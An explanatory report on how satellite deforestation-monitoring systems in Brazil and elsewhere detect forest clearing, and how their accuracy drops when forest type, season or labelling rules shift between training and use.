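# How deforestation-monitoring models hold up when land cover and data change

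## How satellites and models detect deforestation

Satellite deforestation monitoring repeatedly maps forest loss from images of the Earth's surface. Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has mapped clearing in the Brazilian Amazon every year since 1988 through its PRODES series. Since 2004 it has also run DETER, which sends deforestation alerts (notices of probable new clearing, issued within days or weeks) to the agencies that inspect land. University groups in the United States and the Netherlands publish alerts for the tropics as a whole. Environmental agencies use these products to choose where to send inspectors, and banks and commodity buyers use them to screen farms. All of these users are affected by false detections, which mark land as cleared when nobody cleared it in the stated period, and by missed clearings, which are real but absent from the map. Both errors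 tend to be more common when the forest, season or satellite differs from those the system was built for.

Deforestation has a narrower meaning in these maps than in everyday speech. INPE's technical note on the 2025 estimate defines it as the complete removal of primary forest, regardless of how the land is later used (INPE, 2025). This includes the last stage of gradual degradation, when no canopy is left. The definition covers both legal and illegal clearing. A clearing stays on PRODES permanently, even if the owner had a permit or the forest grows back, according to *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental*, INPE's guide to checking farms against the map (Almeida, Amaral and colleagues, 2026).

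### One clearing, from image to polygon

Detecting a clearing from satellite images depends first on pixel size. A nine-hectare clearing in the Amazon covers 900 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image (10-metre pixels), 100 in a Landsat image (30-metre pixels), and about 22 in the images that DETER uses (64-metre pixels).

Software then prepares the image. Komathy and Amali's *A Comprehensive Review of Deforestation Monitoring Using Remote Sensing Imagery* lists the usual corrections, which adjust for the sensor's sensitivity, haze and water vapour, the shading of slopes, and position. Correcting position ensures that the same pixel covers the same ground on every date. If two images are misaligned by one pixel, a thin strip of apparent change shows up along every forest edge.

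A masking program then discards the pixels that show cloud or its shadow, and the gaps have to be filled with data from other dates. INPE now works largely from composites that use the best available pixel for each location from all the Sentinel-2 images taken over sixteen days, so neighbouring pixels can come from different days. Where cloud persists, INPE uses radar.

An automatic system then compares the image with earlier ones and computes a score for each pixel, either a probability of clearing between 0 and 1 or a distance between the new value and the expected one. It marks the pixel as cleared if the score passes a threshold. Software joins adjacent cleared pixels into a polygon, the closed outline of one clearing, and discards polygons smaller than the minimum mapping area. A stricter threshold can therefore shrink a polygon below that minimum. If 840 pixels of a 900-pixel clearing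 pass, the polygon measures 8.4 hectares, which is above the 6.25-hectare minimum that PRODES uses in Amazon forest. If only 600 pass under a stricter threshold, the polygon measures 6 hectares and the software discards the whole clearing, even though most of its pixels were marked as cleared.

In PRODES, trained interpreters identify clearings instead of a model applying a score and a threshold. A senior auditor then reviews and corrects the entire map, according to INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026), and post-processing checks follow before release. Each published polygon carries a year and the date of the image in which the interpreter found the clearing, not the date of felling. The PRODES year runs from 1 August to 31 July, and INPE prefers dry-season images because there is less cloud and cleared land stands out better from natural vegetation. Land cleared in June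 appears on that year's map if the image of the area dates from July, but on the next year's map if the only usable image dates from May.

### What optical sensors and radar measure

Optical sensors record sunlight that the ground reflects, in visible colours and in the near and short-wave infrared. Living leaves absorb most red light and scatter most near-infrared light, while bare soil reflects the two more evenly. The most common index of greenness, the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI), exploits this contrast:

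$$NDVI = \frac{NIR - Red}{NIR + Red}$$

Closed forest with illustrative reflectances of 0.40 in the near infrared and 0.03 in red has an NDVI of 0.86, while bare soil with reflectances of 0.30 and 0.20 has an NDVI of 0.20. The large, sudden drop after clearing makes it one of the easier changes to find in a clear optical image. But NDVI measures green leaves of any kind, so young pasture can raise it again while the forest is still gone.

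Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works day and night and through cloud because it sends its own microwave pulses and measures how much comes back, called the backscatter. In a forest, the pulse bounces among leaves and branches, and part of it returns with its direction of vibration (its polarisation) rotated. Smooth cleared ground deflects more of the pulse away from the satellite and rotates less of it, so backscatter usually drops after clearing, most visibly in the "cross-polarised" channel, which records the rotated part. The drop can be delayed because felled trunks and wet soil also return a strong signal, and a clearing may look much like forest to radar until the owner burns or removes the debris. Radar images also contain grainy noise called speckle, which software has to smooth before comparing single pixels.

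Optical and radar systems also differ in speed. In *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation or Vegetation Disturbance Globally*, Berger, Carter and colleagues (2026) report that optical observations are one to four days apart, which helps most in places with a dry season, while the radar system can take up to twelve days to detect a change but does not need a clear sky.

### Interpreters

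Until 2022, PRODES relied entirely on people interpreting images. An interpreter compares at least one image from the current year with images from the two years before, looking for changes in tone, colour, shape, texture and context. The method maps only clearing that has appeared since the previous year's image. An exclusion mask covers all previously mapped clearing, and new polygons may not overlap it. PRODES then adds each year's polygons to the mask.

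The mask stops INPE from counting the same land twice. If an interpreter mapping 2022 finds a clearing that was missed in 2021 but already visible in that year's image, they label it "residue" (class r2022) instead of new deforestation (class d2022). Almeida and colleagues advise against using residue to judge a farm, because nobody knows exactly when the clearing happened.

The minimum mapping area is a by-product of how INPE drew its first maps. Interpreters drew them on tracing paper over printed images at a scale of 1:250,000, and the smallest patch they could draw, one square millimetre, represented 6.25 hectares. INPE now maps Amazon forest clearings down to 1 hectare, but it keeps those under 6.25 hectares in a separate file so that the yearly rate stays comparable with 1988. As a result, a clearing that grows from four hectares in 2021 to seven in 2022 can enter the main map as if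 all seven hectares were cleared in 2022.

INPE's documents differ on how far software has since entered this work. Almeida (2025), a set of slides by the head of the monitoring programme, shows a self-organising map, an algorithm that groups pixels with similar histories without using any labels. Analysts then name the groups and inspect the result by eye. The 2026 guide describes artificial intelligence as something INPE is still working to incorporate. INPE has gone further with a separate map of all clearing up to the end of 2020, made for the European Union's deforestation rule. INPE (2025) reports that a machine-learning algorithm classified stacks of Sentinel images for this map. It includes clearings that PRODES 2020 lacked, because the new map uses finer images or because it runs to 31 December.

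The advantage of interpretation over the automatic methods is that a person can take account of a new road leading to the patch, or the straight edge of a field. But interpretation is slow and expensive, and two interpreters can disagree, so INPE relies on written interpretation keys and a full audit.

### Tests on a pixel's history

A statistical test replaces the interpreter's judgement with a prediction. The analyst fits a curve to a pixel's past values, predicts the next one and flags the pixel if the observation falls too far from the prediction. A study of wetlands in the eastern United States, *Isolating Anthropogenic Wetland Loss by Concurrently Tracking Inundation and Land Cover Disturbance*, gives a simple version. Its authors masked cloud, fitted a curve with one cycle a year to each pixel's NDVI from 2000 to 2018, and flagged values more than three times the pixel's usual error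 away from it:

$$|NDVI_{observed} - NDVI_{predicted}| > 3 \times RMSE$$

RMSE, the root mean square error, is the typical size of the gap between the curve and the data. If a forest pixel has a predicted value of 0.82 and an RMSE of 0.04, the test flags any value below 0.70. BFAST Monitor, a widely known related test, also models the expected series and looks for a break. *Current remote sensing approaches to monitoring forest degradation* describes its use in the Kafa zone of Ethiopia, where large negative breaks indicated deforestation and small ones degradation.

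DIST-ALERT, a global system from the University of Maryland and NASA, compares each new observation with earlier ones instead of fitting a curve. According to *DIST-ALERT*, from Maryland's GLAD laboratory, the baseline is all cloud-free observations from around the same time of year, within a 31-day window, in the previous three years. One test measures how far the percentage of ground under vegetation has fallen below the lowest value in that baseline. A second measures how far the pixel's colours lie from their usual range. For example, if the lowest August vegetation cover in an evergreen forest was 85% over the past three years and a new August image shows 20%, the loss is 65 percentage points. In a dry forest that drops its leaves, the lowest August value might be 40%, so a new reading of 35% would be a loss of only 5 percentage points.

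The version on Global Forest Watch, a public monitoring website, shows losses of at least 30%. Two or three anomalous observations give an alert low confidence and four or more give it high confidence, according to Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*. "It's basically an anomaly detector," Matthew Hansen of the Maryland team told Mongabay in *New satellite platform monitors deforestation across ecosystems worldwide* (2024). *Rapid monitoring of global land change* (2025) lists farming, logging, mining, fire, drought and landslides among the events the system captures, but the system does not attribute a cause to any of them.

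### Neural networks on image pairs

A third approach uses a neural network to compare two images of the same place from different years and map the pixels where forest was cleared in between. It needs neither an interpreter for each image nor a long series of images. Engineers train the network on thousands of labeled examples, adjusting its weights until its maps resemble the reference data, which are the labels they treat as correct.

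*Identification of Deforestation Areas in the Amazon Rainforest Using Change Detection Models* (Konishi and Pedrini, 2025) compares several such networks. The simplest arrangement, early fusion, stacks the two images and processes them together. A Siamese network processes each image separately and compares the results later. Some of the networks used only convolutions, which combine each pixel with its near neighbours, while others added self-attention, which relates distant parts of the image to each other. Konishi and Pedrini expected self-attention to help because clearings seldom appear in isolation. They also removed predicted patches below a certain size and combined the outputs of several networks. Their best combination reached an F1 score (a joint measure of the two kinds of error, defined below) of 80.41%.

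That figure is based on images from three Landsat scenes near two Amazon highways, all taken in June or July of 2017 to 2019, and on labels from PRODES, which leaves out clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. If a network correctly marked a four-hectare clearing, it would be counted as a false detection. If the clearing later grew past 6.25 hectares, the label would show new deforestation on land that was bare in both images. The score therefore measures agreement with PRODES, including its conventions, in one part of the Amazon during the dry season.

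Some newer systems combine a neural network with a test of each pixel against its own history. *Deep Self-Supervised Disturbance Mapping with the OPERA Sentinel-1 Radiometric Terrain Corrected SAR* (2025) describes a transformer, a type of neural network, trained to predict from earlier radar images the range of values each pixel should show next. The training needed no human labels because the later images supplied the correct values. The network outperformed two earlier radar methods, but the comparison covered only three natural disasters, so it is weak evidence of how well the network detects forest clearing.

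### The alert systems

DETER still depends mainly on people. INPE's interpreters examine new images every day, auditors check their polygons, and the alerts go to enforcement agencies (Almeida, Perez and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoramento oficial da vegetação nativa brasileira por imagens de satélite*). The satellites return every one or two days, but their images are coarse and the minimum area is 3 hectares. A separate branch, DETER-R, detects clearing automatically in radar images. INPE warns against using DETER to measure area. Its Amazon detections drop from November to April, the cloudiest months, and the count alone is not enough to tell whether people cleared less or clouds hid more. *Mapeamento além das florestas* (Messias, Camilotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that since August 2023 DETER alerts have also covered some 280,000 square kilometres of savanna and other open vegetation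 in the Amazon that the older systems had left out.

Outside Brazil the main systems are automatic.

| System | Operator | Images | What triggers an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLAD-L | University of Maryland | Landsat, optical, 30 m | Signs of tree cover loss, confirmed by later observations |
| GLAD-S2 | University of Maryland | Sentinel-2, optical, 10 m | A method similar to GLAD-L's |
| RADD | Wageningen University | Sentinel-1, radar, 10 m | Signs of loss in radar images, confirmed by later passes |
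| DIST-ALERT | University of Maryland and NASA | Landsat and Sentinel-2, optical, 30 m | Vegetation below its three-year seasonal minimum |
| DIST-ALERT-S1 | NASA's OPERA project | Sentinel-1, radar, 30 m | Departure from the range that a transformer predicts |

DIST-ALERT-S1 is the newest of these systems. NASA Earthdata's *OPERA Data Access and Tools* announced its release in 2026. Its processing follows much the same order as the nine-hectare example. According to OPERA workshop slides, the software loads the current and past radar images, masks water, smooths speckle, computes the departure in both polarisations and keeps the larger, applies thresholds, and checks the result against earlier alerts before confirming it. An older system, Terra-i, also used neural networks to predict vegetation, but on 250-metre pixels, each covering 6.25 hectares. *Has global deforestation accelerated due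 to the COVID-19 pandemic?* used its alerts, which came out every sixteen days.

Global Forest Watch merges the first four systems in the table into one layer, and gives the highest confidence to places where more than one system raises an alert within 180 days. In the Amazon basin in 2021, when the layer combined three systems, it detected forest loss an average of nine days earlier than any single system. Berger and colleagues, two of whom run these systems, argue that agreement between systems "effectively" eliminates false detections, because different data and algorithms rarely produce the same error. The argument is convincing when a radar alert coincides with an optical one, but weaker for GLAD-L and DIST-ALERT, which both use Landsat and can both produce errors from the same hazy image. Outside the tropics, the layer has only one system, so no other system can confirm its alerts.

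### Precision, recall and F1

An analyst measures the map's errors by comparing it with reference data and counting where the two agree and disagree. The table gives hypothetical counts for 10,000 hectares, 100 of which were actually cleared.

| | Really cleared | Not cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as cleared | 60 | 20 |
| Not marked | 40 | 9,880 |

Precision is the share of marked land that was really cleared: 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall is the share of really cleared land that the system marked: 60 out of 100, or 60%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, which sits closer to the lower of the two:

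$$F1 = \frac{2 \times precision \times recall}{precision + recall} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} = 0.67$$

Overall accuracy, the share of all land labelled correctly, is 99.4% in this example. Because clearing is rare, a map that marked none would still reach 99.0%, so overall accuracy is of little use to a landholder or an inspector. F1 is also limited, because different combinations of precision and recall can give the same score. Konishi and Pedrini's F1 of 80.41% could come from precision and recall of about 80% each, or from precision of 95% and recall of 70%, which would mean far fewer wrong accusations but far more missed clearing.

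### Three kinds of distribution shift

All of these numbers hold for the data on which someone measured them. Write *x* for the images of a place and *y* for its label, 1 if someone cleared it in the stated period and 0 if not. The joint distribution *p(x, y)* gives how often each combination of image and label occurs, and it splits in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y)$$

Distribution shift means that *p(x, y)* differs between the data engineers used to build a model and the data they later apply it to. The difference can lie in any of the factors of *p(x, y)*.

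The images may change, which is a change in *p(x)*. For example, a model may be trained on flat lowland forest and then used on steep hills, where shaded slopes are dark in a way that its training images seldom were. Komathy and Amali note that such shading often triggers false detections. A careful interpreter would still label each image by the same rule, but the model was trained on few images like these.

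Clearing may become more or less common, which is a change in *p(y)*. Suppose that a model finds 80% of real clearing and wrongly marks 1% of uncleared land. In 10,000 hectares along a new road, where a tenth of the forest has been cleared, it marks 800 hectares correctly and 90 wrongly, a precision of 90%. In a reserve of the same size with only 10 hectares of clearing, it marks 8 correctly and about 100 wrongly, and precision drops to 7%. The model is the same in both places, and so is the appearance of cleared and standing forest, *p(x|y)*. The rate of clearing in the training data can also differ from the rate in the land being monitored. For example, Konishi and Pedrini describe an earlier study, by Alshehri and colleagues, that left out training examples with less than 10% deforestation to balance the data.

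The correct label for the same images may also change, which is a change in *p(y|x)*. (A change in *p(y)* also alters *p(y|x)*, but only through the base rate, and an analyst who knows the new rate can correct for it. The third kind of change is what remains after that correction.) If a pair of images shows four hectares of Amazon forest turning to bare soil, the clearing counts as deforestation in INPE's map for the European rule, which has a minimum of half a hectare, but not in the main PRODES layer, where the minimum is 6.25 hectares. A network trained on the PRODES labels would make errors on the other set even if every image were identical. An analyst can often detect a change in *p(x)* without labels by comparing new images with old ones. A change in the labeling rule doesn't affect the images, so finding it takes fresh reference data, or at least a close reading of the labeling method.

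## Why a model trained in one forest fails in another

A model can lose most of its accuracy in a new forest even when the satellite, the season and the source of the labels stay the same. Soto Vega, Lobo Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Generalization Capacity of Convolutional Neural Networks and Vision Transformers*, measured this loss at three sites in the Brazilian states of Rondônia, Pará and Maranhão. They trained two kinds of neural network at each site and tested every network at all three.

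The Rondônia site has open rainforest, which has many palms and gets less rain than dense rainforest. The Pará site has dense rainforest of tall trees. The Maranhão site is in the transition zone between the Amazon and the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, and many trees there drop their leaves in the dry season. For each site, the team used one pair of Landsat 8 images taken about a year apart, with the PRODES polygons for that interval as labels.

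| Site | Forest | Image pair | Cleared before the first image | Newly cleared, as a share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rondônia | Open rainforest | July 2016, July 2017 | 69% | 5.6% |
| Pará | Dense rainforest | August 2016, July 2017 | 32% | 4.3% |
| Maranhão | Seasonal, leaf-shedding | August 2017, August 2018 | 40% | 4.9% |

The clearing rates in the last column, calculated from the published pixel counts, are similar, so a change in how common clearing is, *p(y)*, can explain little of the loss in performance. The sites differ most in how cleared and standing forest look, *p(x|y)*.

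One network, DeepLabv3+, uses only convolutions, some of which skip pixels to cover a wider area. The other, UNETR, comes from medical imaging. It cuts the image into patches, uses a transformer to relate every patch to every other, and then draws the map with convolutions. Both received the two images stacked, in squares of 64 by 64 pixels (about 1.9 km on a side). The team used about a fifth of each site for training and most of the rest for testing, so even the "home" scores come from land that was not in the training data. Each F1 score is the average of three training runs.

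| Network | Trained in | Tested in Rondônia | Tested in Pará | Tested in Maranhão |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | Rondônia | **64.9%** | 6.1% | 45.3% |
| DeepLabv3+ | Pará | 38.5% | **73.3%** | 54.3% |
| DeepLabv3+ | Maranhão | 50.4% | 64.7% | **68.7%** |
| UNETR | Rondônia | **66.4%** | 6.4% | 29.3% |
| UNETR | Pará | 25.5% | **80.3%** | 35.8% |
| UNETR | Maranhão | 43.4% | 71.3% | **75.9%** |

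DeepLabv3+ scores 73.3% in Pará when trained there, 64.7% when trained in Maranhão and 6.1% when trained in Rondônia. The loss also depends on the direction of transfer, as the network trained in Pará scores 38.5% in Rondônia, about six times the Rondônia network's score in Pará. The distance between sites predicts the loss poorly. The Rondônia network did far better in Maranhão than in Pará, although the Maranhão site is roughly 2,200 km away and the Pará site 1,600 km.

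### Which error grows

The precision and recall figures show whether false detections or missed clearing lowered each F1 score. The published precision and recall for DeepLabv3+ trained in Maranhão give F1 scores of 64.9% in Rondônia and 50.7% in Pará, but the F1 table lists these two scores the other way around. The values for the two test sites seem to be swapped, so the table here switches them back.

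| Tested in | Trained in | DeepLabv3+ precision | DeepLabv3+ recall | UNETR precision | UNETR recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rondônia | Rondônia | 64.1% | 65.8% | 63.6% | 72.4% |
| Rondônia | Pará | 50.8% | 31.4% | 30.8% | 21.7% |
| Rondônia | Maranhão | 58.6% | 44.6% | 47.8% | 41.7% |
| Pará | Pará | 81.5% | 66.8% | 84.3% | 77.0% |
| Pará | Rondônia | 4.4% | 12.6% | 4.3% | 24.3% |
| Pará | Maranhão | 74.1% | 57.8% | 77.6% | 66.7% |
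| Maranhão | Maranhão | 55.0% | 92.1% | 62.7% | 97.4% |
| Maranhão | Rondônia | 43.4% | 48.9% | 22.3% | 53.4% |
| Maranhão | Pará | 38.6% | 91.6% | 22.3% | 96.9% |

These percentages convert into land. For every 100 hectares really cleared, a network misses 100 minus its recall, and the area that it wrongly marks is

$$false\ hectares = recall \times \frac{1 - precision}{precision}$$

with recall in hectares per 100 and precision as a fraction. In Rondônia, the local DeepLabv3+ misses about 34 hectares and wrongly marks about 37. The version from Pará misses 69 but wrongly marks only about 30. An agency that imported it would accuse slightly fewer people wrongly and overlook twice as much clearing.

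The Pará network misses deforestation in Rondônia, but in Maranhão its main error is marking deforestation where there was none. It misses only 8 hectares in 100 there, the same as the local network, but wrongly marks about 146 hectares, compared with 75 for the local network. UNETR does worse, with false detections rising from about 58 hectares after local training to about 338 after training in Pará.

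The networks trained in Rondônia did about as well as chance in Pará. About 4.3% of the land there was newly cleared, so marking land at random would give a precision of about 4.3%. The two networks reached 4.4% and 4.3%. If the test area had the same rate of clearing as the whole site, DeepLabv3+ marked about 13% of the cleared land and almost the same share of the standing forest, about 12%.

### The class-complexity explanation

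The explanation that Soto Vega and colleagues offer predates their experiment. In his thesis, *Deep Learning-Based Domain Adaptation for Change Detection in Tropical Forests* (2021), Soto Vega had tested an earlier convolutional network, U-Net, on sites in the same three states. He also counted the distinct kinds of change at each site, separately for cleared land and standing forest.

The count starts by subtracting the first image from the second, which leaves seven numbers per pixel, one for each band. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the pixels into *k* groups with similar differences. To choose *k*, the analyst repeats the sorting with several values and keeps the one with the highest Calinski–Harabasz score:

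$$CH(k) = \frac{B_k/(k-1)}{W_k/(n-k)}$$

Here *n* is the number of pixels, *B<sub>k</sub>* measures how far apart the groups are, and *W<sub>k</sub>* measures how scattered the pixels are within their groups. The score is high when the groups are compact and well separated. A class that needs many groups is "complex", meaning that its pixels changed in many different ways.

Standing forest was most complex in Maranhão, followed by Rondônia and then Pará. For cleared land the order was reversed. These differences fit local conditions. De Moura, Soto Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deforestation Detection Through Multi-Domain Adaptation with Uncertainty Estimation*, point out that long dry periods change the look of Maranhão's forest even when no trees are cut. In Pará's dense forest, clearing is often incomplete and debris can lie on the ground for years. Some of the loss there comes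 from gradual degradation that leaves vegetation standing, and a little from mining.

In Pará, standing forest looks much the same in both images, so almost any large change is clearing. A network trained only there can score well by marking whatever changed. In Maranhão, it would also mark leafless trees, so recall would stay high but precision would collapse, as happened with both networks trained in Pará. The training data from Maranhão include many examples of forest that changed but is labeled "not cleared", so a network trained there has to learn a narrower sign of clearing. It should then produce few false detections elsewhere, and in Pará it did. Its recall there was 9 to 10 points below that of the local network, which would be expected if Pará's clearings include kinds that are rare in Maranhão.

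Burned clearings give some independent support to the idea that varied clearing is harder to find. Konishi and Pedrini found that their networks tended to miss land cleared with fire, which appears dark magenta in their images. When they replaced those pixels with the texture of an ordinary clearing, the F1 scores of all four networks rose by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

### How far three sites can support it

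The explanation fits the Pará network's results in Maranhão well, but it fits the Rondônia network's results in Pará less well. Rondônia's forest varies more than Pará's, so a network trained there should have learned to ignore harmless change, yet it marked Pará's forest more or less at random. Soto Vega and colleagues suggest that Rondônia's changes represent Pará's poorly because Pará is at the extreme on both counts. But Maranhão is at the opposite extreme on both, and its networks did best in Pará.

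A repeat of the experiment suggests that differences between the two forests may explain less of the collapse than it first seemed. De Moura and colleagues used the same images and labels, but a different version of DeepLabv3+, different training settings and five runs per pair. The scores below, shown with the standard deviation across runs, were their baseline for testing domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new region without labels from it. They were measured before any adaptation.

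| Trained in | Tested in Rondônia | Tested in Pará | Tested in Maranhão |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rondônia | **68.0% ± 1.2** | 40.8% ± 2.3 | 65.4% ± 2.1 |
| Pará | 20.9% ± 3.0 | **81.0% ± 0.4** | 51.2% ± 3.6 |
| Maranhão | 47.3% ± 6.7 | 70.3% ± 4.0 | **78.8% ± 5.9** |

The score for models trained in Rondônia and tested in Pará rose from 6.1% to 40.8%, far more than variation between runs could explain. The forests had not changed, so most of the earlier collapse must have come from the network or its training. The score for models trained in Pará and tested in Rondônia fell from 38.5% to 20.9%. An agency that had tested only one version could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about which region's model to borrow.

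The original results and the repeat each support only half of the explanation. If varied forest makes good training data, models trained in Maranhão should do best at other sites, followed by those trained in Rondônia and then Pará. Average F1 at other sites follows that order in 2025 (59%, 53% and 36%), but in 2024 DeepLabv3+ did worst when trained in Rondônia. If varied clearing makes a site hard to map, Pará should be the hardest site for models trained elsewhere, followed by Rondônia and then Maranhão. That order holds for DeepLabv3+ in 2024 but not in 2025, when Rondônia was hardest.

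Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence, because three sites have only six possible rankings and an irrelevant measure would match one time in six by chance. The two measures rank the sites in opposite orders, so it is impossible to tell whether Maranhão is a good training site because its forest varies or because its clearings are uniform. These are also the same three sites for which Soto Vega proposed the explanation. A proper test would use cluster counts alone to predict how well models will perform at sites nobody has tried.

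De Moura and colleagues also trained networks on two sites together, still without adaptation. For Maranhão, training in Pará and Rondônia gave 77.8%, about as good as local training. For Pará, however, combining Maranhão with Rondônia gave 62.4%, below the 70.3% from Maranhão alone. For Rondônia, adding Pará to Maranhão lowered the average from 47.3% to 44.2%, although that difference is within the noise. More varied training data therefore does not always improve results. De Moura and colleagues suspect that Maranhão gains because its thinner forest is easier to clear, which leaves clearings that look alike, while Pará and Rondônia have mixed forms of clearing that do not transfer between the two sites.

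### The transformer away from home

When the models were tested at the site where they were trained, UNETR beat DeepLabv3+ at all three sites, by 1.5 to 7.2 points in F1. (Soto Vega and colleagues mention one exception, but their F1 table has none.) When they were tested at a different site, UNETR lost in four of the six pairings. Both of its wins were in Pará, and one of them, 6.4% against 6.1%, is meaningless. Choosing between the models by their same-site scores would have meant picking the one that did worse elsewhere on average. DeepLabv3+ fell from an average of 69% at the training site to 43% at other sites, and UNETR fell from 74% to 35%.

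Most of UNETR's extra loss comes from false detections. In forests it was not trained on, its precision is lower than DeepLabv3+'s in five of six pairings, while its recall is higher in four. Soto Vega and colleagues mention overfitting, in which a network fits details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere, as one possible cause, but they did not test for it. They call the study a work in progress and ask for trials with more networks and regions.

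Later results do not suggest that transformers always perform poorly on new scenes. Konishi and Pedrini trained four networks on two Amazon scenes and tested them on a third. With default settings, the two networks that contained transformers scored 74.7% and 69.3%, and the two purely convolutional ones scored 65.3% and 60.0%. After the researchers stretched the images' contrast and replaced the burned patches, all four scored between 74.8% and 78.2%, with a transformer still first and a convolutional network close behind. All three scenes were Amazon forest, so the shift was probably milder than the one from Pará to Maranhão. The best transformer at default settings had also started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, which may explain some of its lead.

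### What the scores leave out

The three-site experiment helps isolate the effect of place by using six images from one sensor, all taken in July or August, when skies over these sites are clearest. A system that issues alerts in February or switches to another satellite would have to handle a change of season or sensor as well as a change of forest. Each site has only one pair of images, and Maranhão's pair is a year later than the others, so the comparison cannot separate differences between places from differences between years.

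The scoring rules also exclude some of the land that is hardest to classify. Soto Vega and colleagues ignored a strip two pixels wide around the outside of every PRODES polygon because converting polygons to pixels makes their edges unreliable. A square nine-hectare clearing covers 10 by 10 Landsat pixels, and the strip around it contains another 96, so the excluded area is almost as large as the clearing. A network could draw the clearing 60 metres too wide on every side without lowering its score. On a farm, that error could put a legal field inside the mapped clearing.

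They also left out clearings below the PRODES minimum, which is 6.25 hectares at the two Amazon sites and 1 hectare in Maranhão, so the labelling rule differs slightly between the sites too. Missing a four-hectare clearing would lower a network's recall in Maranhão but not in Pará.

The scores also exclude land cleared before the first image. In Rondônia that is 69% of the site, much of it probably pasture and cropland, where ploughing or burning can look like fresh clearing. Brazil can exclude such land in practice with the PRODES mask, but a country without a reliable baseline map would get false detections there that the experiment leaves out. For all these reasons, even a model's scores at the site where it was trained are probably higher than an agency would get in daily use, and the losses between sites occurred even under favourable conditions.

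### Newer networks and other continents

Newer networks score higher in unfamiliar forests, but they probably have not narrowed the gap between those scores and their scores in the forests they were trained on. The 2025 DeepLabv3+ averaged 49% in unfamiliar forests, 6 points more than the 2024 version. Its average in familiar forests rose by 7 points, to 76%, so the gap stayed at about 26 points. Konishi and Pedrini's best score on an unseen scene was much higher, at 80.4%, but without a score for the same networks after training in that scene, nobody can say how much accuracy they lost.

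Many published scores come from testing a model in the same forest where it was trained. *Unsupervised multi-target domain adaptation for deforestation detection in tropical rainforest* (Ortega Adarme, da Costa and colleagues, 2024) notes that several earlier studies tested deforestation networks on data much like their training data, and warns that accuracy falls substantially when the two differ.

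Comparable tests of deforestation detection from Africa or Asia are hard to find, so the nearest evidence comes from related mapping tasks. *Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) describes a model that outlines farm fields, trained on images from nine European countries. Its developers tested it on four images from each of 100 countries. They scored how well its outlines matched real fields using mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.332 on images from Europe, 0.314 on those from Latin America, 0.251 on those from Africa, and 0.161 on those from Asia and Oceania.

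The model did almost as well in Latin America as in Europe, so its developers argue that the low scores elsewhere reflect harder landscapes, with small fields and faint boundaries, and have little to do with which regions were in the training data. That is plausible for Latin America, but the test can't confirm it for Africa and Asia because it didn't include a model trained on local fields. The landscape would explain the low score in Asia if a local model also scored 0.161 there, whereas a local score of 0.30 would mean the European training was the cause.

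*Mapping and Classification of Trees Outside Forests using Deep Learning* (2025), a German study, found that landscape type mattered more than distance when a model for mapping hedges, tree rows and small groves was moved between four regions. The model transferred best between two northern regions that are hundreds of kilometres apart but share flat land and a history of small farms. It did worse in a region with large fields from the era of collective farming and in a hilly region with extensive forest. Accuracy fell for every class, but least for forest, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who only needs to map forest.

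A model trained elsewhere can still fail within forest when its task is more detailed than telling forest from non-forest. *Sub-Meter Canopy Height Synthesis from Sentinel-2 via Anchored Residual Flow* (2026) reports on a model that estimates tree height, trained in the United States and applied without adjustment to twelve areas abroad. In New Zealand, where the mean canopy height ranged from 11 to 25 metres, its average error was between 7.8 and 14.5 metres. In Norway the errors were smaller, at 4.0 to 7.7 metres, but the mean canopy height was only 4 to 5 metres, so the typical error was about as large as the canopy height or larger.

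Deforestation researchers could copy a design from work on forest biomass. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (2026) sets out three models each for Africa, South Asia and South America: one trained only on the region's own data, one on data from everywhere else, and one on everything. The difference between the first two shows how much accuracy is lost without local labels, and the third shows whether a single global model can avoid that loss. Researchers could run the same comparison on forest clearing in, say, the Congo Basin and Borneo to estimate how much accuracy governments there risk losing by using a model from Brazil.

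## Changes on the land that look like deforestation or hide it

A model can also fail in the forest it was trained on, because forests lose leaves, burn, flood and regrow without anyone converting the land to another use. AIRCAS's *Global Map Reveals One-third of World's Forests Disturbed in Two Decades* (2026), a notice from a Chinese research institute, reports that 31% of the world's forest area, about 1.25 billion hectares, was disturbed between 2000 and 2020. The dataset behind that figure separates disturbances into eleven types, including fire, logging, shifting cultivation and urban expansion. Most definitions still count the land as forest after many of these disturbances. A satellite records only the leaves, wood, soil and water present when it passes, so different events can produce the same pixel values.

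### Seasonal leaf loss

When a savanna or dry forest sheds its leaves, branches and soil show through, and its greenness falls much as it would after felling. For example, a forest might have an NDVI (a measure of greenness) of 0.75 in July and 0.40 in September, while bare soil has an NDVI of 0.20. Between a July image and a later September image, the NDVI of standing forest drops by 0.35. Between two September images, clearing the forest lowers its NDVI by only 0.20. A model that flags every drop above 0.15 would detect the clearing in the September pair, but it would flag the whole forest in the July–September pair. Raising the threshold to 0.40 would prevent that error but miss the clearing in the September pair.

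In *OpenForest*, a review of open forest data, Ouaknine, Kattenborn and colleagues (2023) warn that what a model learns from summer images may not hold in the same place in autumn. They add that a model can use seasonal change because, unlike an insect outbreak, it is predictable. Fitted yearly curves and same-month comparisons both rely on this predictability. The networks in the three-site Brazilian experiment had only two images of each place, which probably contributed to the false detections that networks trained in evergreen Pará made in Maranhão, where the forest sheds its leaves.

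Choosing images from the same month helps, but in savanna the cloudless months are usually also when trees have no leaves. Cloud-free images may therefore be the ones in which felled and standing trees look most alike.

### Drought

In a drought, trees shed their leaves earlier, stay bare longer, or shed leaves when they would normally stay green. Drier leaves also reflect more short-wave infrared light, which makes them look more like dry soil. A drier canopy and drier ground usually weaken the returned radar signal, as clearing does.

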